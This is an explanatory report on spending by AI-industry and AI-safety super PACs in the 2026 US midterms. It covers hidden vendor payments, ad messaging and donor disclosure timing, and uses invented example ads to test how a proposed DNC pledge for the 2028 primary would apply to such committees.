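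Past cases give the complaint some support. Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted that he had paid a phone-bank company through another vendor because he didn't want his campaign associated with the company, which had links to former Klan leader David Duke. The FEC treated the hidden payments as a violation. It also took action against Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

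But the FEC hasn't always agreed with Campaign Legal Center. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. They thought a committee had to name a subcontractor only if the vendor was just passing the money on. Even on that narrower view, Lantern and Summit Ridge could be in trouble if they do no work of their own. The complaint's evidence that they do none is fairly strong but circumstantial, because it shows that the companies look unusual but not where the money went.

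Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, but it didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC lacked a quorum to act on the complaint, so the allegation remains unproven.

The arrangement hides the pollsters, consultants and ad makers who work for Leading the Future's network, but not the group's donors. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that some of these vendors may not want to be identified. A consultant who works for both a campaign and a super PAC can also be evidence of illegal coordination, and rivals and reporters can't look for such overlaps without knowing who the consultants are.

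### What the ads were about

Koltai found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI, and that they appealed to whichever party's voters they were aimed at. The analysis for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns that promoted or opposed midterm candidates. The examples come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads on Google's services, and from a search covering 1 January to 23 October 2026.

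Leading the Future funded two committees whose ads took different sides on Trump. Think Big told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The ads from Public First's arms in Texas also took different sides on Trump, depending on the audience. Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy PAC supported the Democrat Colin Allred.

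The study covers online video, so the networks may have talked about AI more in their mailings or on television, though they had no obvious reason to. A committee that wants to elect someone will use whatever message works best, which may not be the candidate's position on AI. Fairshake's 2024 ads also rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

The networks may also have avoided the subject because AI money is unpopular. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them. The poll was paid for by Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, which had an interest in the result. People also tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. Even if the real effect is much smaller, it gives both networks a reason to keep AI out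 of their ads.

The law requires a super PAC to put its name on its ads, but most viewers wouldn't have known from names like "Think Big" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" that AI investors or an AI safety group had paid for the ads. To find out, they would have had to look up the committee and then its donors.

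## Applying the pledge to the AI committees' money

Neither Leading the Future nor Public First, the two big AI networks, appears to have announced a plan for the 2028 presidential primary. If either gets involved, what the pledge requires will depend mostly on which committee in the network pays for the ads.

### Money since October 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there was no confirmed transfer of tens of millions of dollars between AI committees since the start of October, but the main public trackers are not enough to rule one out. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows ads up to 1 December but donations only up to 30 September. The FEC's post-general reports, which cover 15 October to 23 November, were due on 3 December. A committee that moved money after 23 November may not have to report it until 31 January 2027.

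Citation Needed lists Leading the Future's network as having no cash left, although its committees reported $34 million shortly before the election. Missing data is a more likely explanation than the money having been spent or moved, since the same site shows a zero balance for Public First's network.

Building the Future, the newest super PAC in Leading the Future's network, had raised nothing by 30 September. It then reported $2.51 million of ads supporting Senator Darline Graham, so either someone gave it money after that date or it bought the ads on credit. Leading the Future is the obvious source because it finances the other committees, but the trackers show no donor, date or stated purpose.

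Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. If the network had been counting on that money, its absence may explain part of the gap between the $140 million the network said it had raised and the much smaller sum in its main super PAC's filings.

The best-documented case of tens of millions of dollars reaching super PACs late in the campaign has no known link to AI. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report about a cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the midterms. A nonprofit that had formed weeks earlier and doesn't have to name its donors gave them at least $26 million. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit.

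Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation that campaigns on AI, has announced a research plan with 2028 in mind. It spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that it will start with $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI. Its co-founders include Rob Flaherty, who warned that the pledge could leave candidates outgunned. He has first-hand knowledge of outside groups and may also have an interest in how the DNC treats them. The research does not trigger the pledge, but if the group later bought ads for a presidential contender, its legal form would determine whether the contender had to denounce them.

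### Following $5 million to an ad

A transfer between committees doesn't trigger the duty to denounce, because it isn't an ad and doesn't promote or oppose a candidate. For outside groups, the DNC's rule page limits the duty to advertising. The page also lets campaigns report "raising or spending" that they think breaks the pledge, but the only fundraising it restricts is joint fundraising with party committees.

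A transfer that Leading the Future made in the 2026 cycle shows how far money can travel before the pledge would apply:

1. In August and September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million.
2. On 15 December 2025, Leading the Future sent $5 million to Think Big, its arm for Democratic races, according to Transformer.
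3. On 23 January 2026, Think Big recorded $326,003 of spending against Alex Bores, the New York congressional candidate. By 20 February it had recorded about $1.5 million against him since the transfer, based on the entries that Transformer lists, though a few of those may be duplicates.
4. Think Big paid most of its money to Lantern, the Delaware company, so the trail in the FEC's records ends there.

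Bores was running for Congress, so the pledge wouldn't have covered the ads. If he had been running for president under the 2028 rules, the pledge could first have applied at the third step, when Think Big bought ads against him. His Democratic rivals would then have had to denounce Think Big, but not Leading the Future, which had supplied the money without buying any ads.

No one can trace an individual donor's dollars through this chain. Leading the Future had pooled the gifts, so the $5 million came in roughly equal parts from the venture capitalists and the Brockmans. Think Big had recorded $118,350 of spending against Bores on 10 December, five days before the transfer. It probably paid for that out of a $500,000 gift from the investor Ron Conway. NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, reported that his gift was the only other money Think Big received in late 2025.

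Because the pledge applies to the buyer of an ad, a committee that only funds others can avoid being denounced. Leading the Future is such a committee. Its affiliates bought nearly all of the network's $37.6 million of election ads. If it worked the same way in 2028, a dozen candidates could denounce its affiliate Think Big without any required statement naming Leading the Future, which is better known. The DNC could fix this by adding the buyer's main funders to the form.

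Public First's network has a similar structure but starts with a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer shows that the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, got most of its money from that nonprofit and about $4 million from the super PAC called Public First. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that such secrecy is a bigger problem when a nonprofit funds super PACs than when it pays for its own educational work. This distinction is fair because super PACs would otherwise have to name the people behind the money.

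A super PAC can also give money to a nonprofit. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million to its own nonprofit, Build American AI. The gift appears in the super PAC's filing, but any other money the nonprofit raised may stay secret. If Build American AI bought a presidential ad, a voter could learn that Leading the Future had given it $5 million, but not whether that money paid for the ad.

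### Five invented ads

Suppose Governor Adler, Senator Brandt and Mayor Cruz are the only Democrats in the race and have all signed the pledge. The groups and sums below are invented, and in each case a rival campaign reports the ad in time.

| Ad | Who must denounce it | What voters can learn about the donors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bright Harbor, a super PAC funded by AI investors, spends $6 million on television ads praising Adler | Adler | Bright Harbor's name from the ad; its donors from the FEC, possibly months later |
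| 2. Better Neighbors, a super PAC funded by Bright Harbor, spends $2 million on online ads attacking Brandt | Adler and Cruz | At first only its name; later, that Bright Harbor paid; the investors only from Bright Harbor's own reports |
| 3. Careful Machines, a 501(c)(4) that wants stricter AI rules, spends $500,000 on a mailing supporting Cruz | Cruz | Usually only the nonprofit's name |
| 4. An AI company spends $4 million of its own money on television ads praising Adler | Nobody | The company's name, from the ad itself |
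| 5. A 501(c)(4) spends $3 million on online ads for a national AI law, with no candidate in them | Nobody | Usually only the nonprofit's name |

The first ad is the simplest case. Adler has to make her statement whether the ad is about AI or, more likely, jobs and housing. Bright Harbor's donors and its views on AI don't affect the ruling.

In the second case, Adler has to make a statement about a group that is helping her by attacking her opponent. Cruz has to make the same statement, although the AI investors may dislike him as much as they dislike Brandt. The two statements would look alike on the DNC's tracker, so a voter would have to know about the first ad to guess which candidate the investors prefer.

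The third ad is awkward for Cruz if he wants stricter AI rules himself, because he has to denounce spending by a group whose policy he shares. If the DNC allows candidates to add remarks, he might say that he still agrees with the group's aims. The pledge treats his supporters the same as Adler's, even though the sum is smaller.

The fourth ad gives voters the clearest information about who paid, because it shows the company's name on the screen, while the first ad shows only "Bright Harbor". But the pledge doesn't require anyone to denounce the fourth ad. It also wouldn't apply if a trade association bought the ad instead, and voters would then see the association's name without learning which members had paid.

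Some AI companies probably couldn't use this route, because FEC rules bar federal contractors from paying for election ads and several of the largest sell to the government. A trade association or a legally separate subsidiary might still be able to buy the ad. A company would also have to let its brand be publicly tied to a candidate, which many would rather avoid.

The fifth ad is exempt because it concerns a policy. But suppose Brandt is the only contender who opposes the national law, and the ad runs in an early-voting state with the line "Don't let Washington politicians kill this bill". Under the DNC's test, an ad can oppose a candidacy without naming the candidate, so Brandt could argue that voters would recognise her. She would probably lose, because the line could also refer to a few hundred members of Congress.

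The networks' past ads make this exemption more important. Koltai found that their ads for and against candidates often didn't mention AI, while Build American AI's campaigns have been about AI policy. If the networks kept to that pattern in 2028, candidates would mostly have to denounce ads about other subjects, and the groups could advertise their views on AI regulation without any candidate having to object.

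### Does an affiliate count as a new organisation?

Candidates have to denounce "a specific organization's" spending only once, but the DNC hasn't defined what counts as an organisation. In the invented example, Adler denounces Bright Harbor after the first ad, but it is unclear whether Adler has to make a second statement when Better Neighbors attacks Brandt.

On the most natural reading of the pledge, a candidate must make a separate statement about each of the two super PACs, because they have separate names, accounts and FEC registrations, and the DNC applies its test to the group that paid for the ad. With 12 candidates, a network of four super PACs could then require up to 48 statements, compared with 12 if the DNC treated the network as one organisation.

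If each committee is counted separately, a hostile donor could use several small groups to increase the number of statements Adler makes, and voters might not realise that the same few people had funded all the committees listed on the tracker.

But treating the network as one organisation would be worse. Once Adler had denounced Bright Harbor, its donors could start Better Neighbors and any number of other groups to support her, and she would not have to make another statement. The DNC would also have to decide which committees belonged to each network. It would be better to require a statement for each committee and have the tracker show the links between them.

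The DNC could often find those links in public records. Citation Needed's *Networks* identifies related committees from FEC filings, records of transfers and news reports. Leading the Future's payments to Think Big, for example, leave little doubt that the two are linked. But a new committee may start advertising before it has filed anything that shows a link. When Building the Future's ads began in mid-October, its latest figures showed no donations. A campaign would have had to rely on the group's own announcements, its staff or its treasurer to connect it to the network.

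### Donor disclosure and the debates

A candidate may have to denounce a super PAC long before voters can find out who funds it. Within a day or two of a large ad purchase, the group reports how much it spent and on whom, but it names its donors only in its regular reports.

A super PAC can choose how often to file those reports. The monthly schedule, printed on the FEC form that Leading the Future used for its report, puts most deadlines on the 20th of the following month. Otherwise, a super PAC files every six months in a year without federal elections and every three months in an election year. The choice makes a big difference, so the table applies both schedules to three possible gifts in the 2028 race.

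| Date of the gift | Donor public by, if the group files monthly | Donor public by, on the slower schedule | Debates planned between the gift and the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2027 | 20 February 2027 | 31 July 2027 | The first two |
| 1 August 2027 | 20 September 2027 | 31 January 2028 | Three in 2027 and some in January 2028 |
| 5 January 2028 | 20 February 2028 | 15 April 2028, or earlier in a pre-primary report | Up to seven |

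A group on the slower schedule generally has to file an extra report before a primary in which it is spending money. That report is due 12 days before the vote but covers donations only up to 20 days before. A donor who gives after that date can remain undisclosed until the state has voted.

Some donations in the Bores race came too late for a pre-primary report, whether or not anyone planned it. New York voted on 23 June 2026, so that report would have covered donations only through 3 June. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First's super PACs about $2.15 million in total between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed. Dario Amodei had given his $1 million on 4 May, but news of it came on 16 July, in Baeza Garcia's (2026) *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, more than three weeks after Bores lost.

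Leading the Future took longer to disclose its donors. The super PAC received its first $25 million in August 2025 and reported it at the end of January 2026, about seven weeks after Think Big began spending against Bores. The delay mattered less than it might have because the press had named the network's main backers when it launched, but a group that wanted to hide its donors for those five months could legally have done so.

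The DNC can't change the FEC's calendar, but it could ask each group named in a report for a list of its large donors and note on the tracker whether the group answered. Most groups would probably ignore the request, but voters would at least see that they had.

One advantage of the mismatch is that the DNC can rule on complaints without waiting for donor reports, because whether the pledge covers an ad depends on the buyer's legal form. In June 2027, for example, it could decide a complaint about Bright Harbor without knowing whether an AI investor, a union or someone else had paid.

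### What a campaign would need as evidence

Whatever standard of proof the DNC adopts, a campaign could build a strong report from four kinds of material:

- **The ad:** a recording, screenshot or copy of the mailing, with the date and place it ran. It should include the line naming whoever paid.
- **The buyer's legal form:** an FEC registration for a super PAC. For a 501(c)(4), tax records or the group's own description of its status will usually do.
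- **The purchase:** an FEC spending report, a television station's public file on political ads or an entry in an online ad archive such as Google's.
- **The effect on a candidate:** the words or images that promote or oppose someone's candidacy. An FEC report that marks the spending as "support" or "oppose" would nearly settle the point.

Mail is the hardest medium to document because no public archive collects it, so a campaign would depend on supporters who kept their leaflets. A new nonprofit can also be difficult to classify. Its first annual tax return may not be due until after the primary, and a generic name could belong to a 501(c)(4), a trade association or an ordinary company. Only a 501(c)(4) would be covered, so the reporting campaign needs evidence of the group's legal status.

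A rival reporting an ad doesn't need to show that the group behind it is connected to AI or know which consultants made it. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports an allegation that Think Big and American Mission passed more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies. That wouldn't stop a rival from reporting a Think Big ad, because the super PAC is still the buyer.

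The hidden contractors would matter more if a rival complained to the FEC that Adler's campaign had broken federal coordination law by planning the ad with Bright Harbor. If Bright Harbor's reports named only a shell company, the rival couldn't look for a shared consultant and would need other evidence, such as an email or a witness.

### Could denouncing an AI committee help a candidate?

A candidate might welcome the chance to make a statement against the AI industry's money. Most voters in the Guardrails Alliance poll said that support from an AI super PAC would count against a candidate. David Shor, a prominent Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in November that AI is a rare issue on which voters in both parties favour regulation, ABC News reported. Shor was talking about policy, not donors, but his remark suggests that few Democratic primary voters would object to such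 a statement.

The midterm results are weaker evidence. Graham, the AI super PACs' biggest general election bet, lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the industry network's rival, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly across the country that year. The losses don't show that voters were punishing candidates for their AI money, or that most voters knew about it.

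Denouncing Bright Harbor's ads creates a problem for Adler, because it may alert viewers that AI investors paid for them. Her statement gives reporters a reason to look into the group, and the resulting headline may be "AI investors spend $6 million on Adler". If she has supported the industry's policies, voters may notice a connection they would otherwise have missed. If she has a record of voting for strict AI laws, she can plausibly say that she never wanted the help.

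Brandt, the target of the second ad, has a better opportunity. She doesn't have to denounce anything, and she can tell voters that AI investors are trying to stop her, citing her rivals' statements as confirmation that the attack was real. Bores made similar use of the spending against him but still lost, which suggests that an attack by the industry can bring a candidate attention without bringing enough votes.

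The benefit to Cruz of disowning the group is doubtful. Voters who want stricter AI rules may wonder why he is rejecting a group that wants them too. Others may approve because they hear only "AI group." The poll doesn't show which reaction would be more common. Cruz's rivals could attack him for taking help from "AI money" even if all of it came from people who wanted to restrain the industry.
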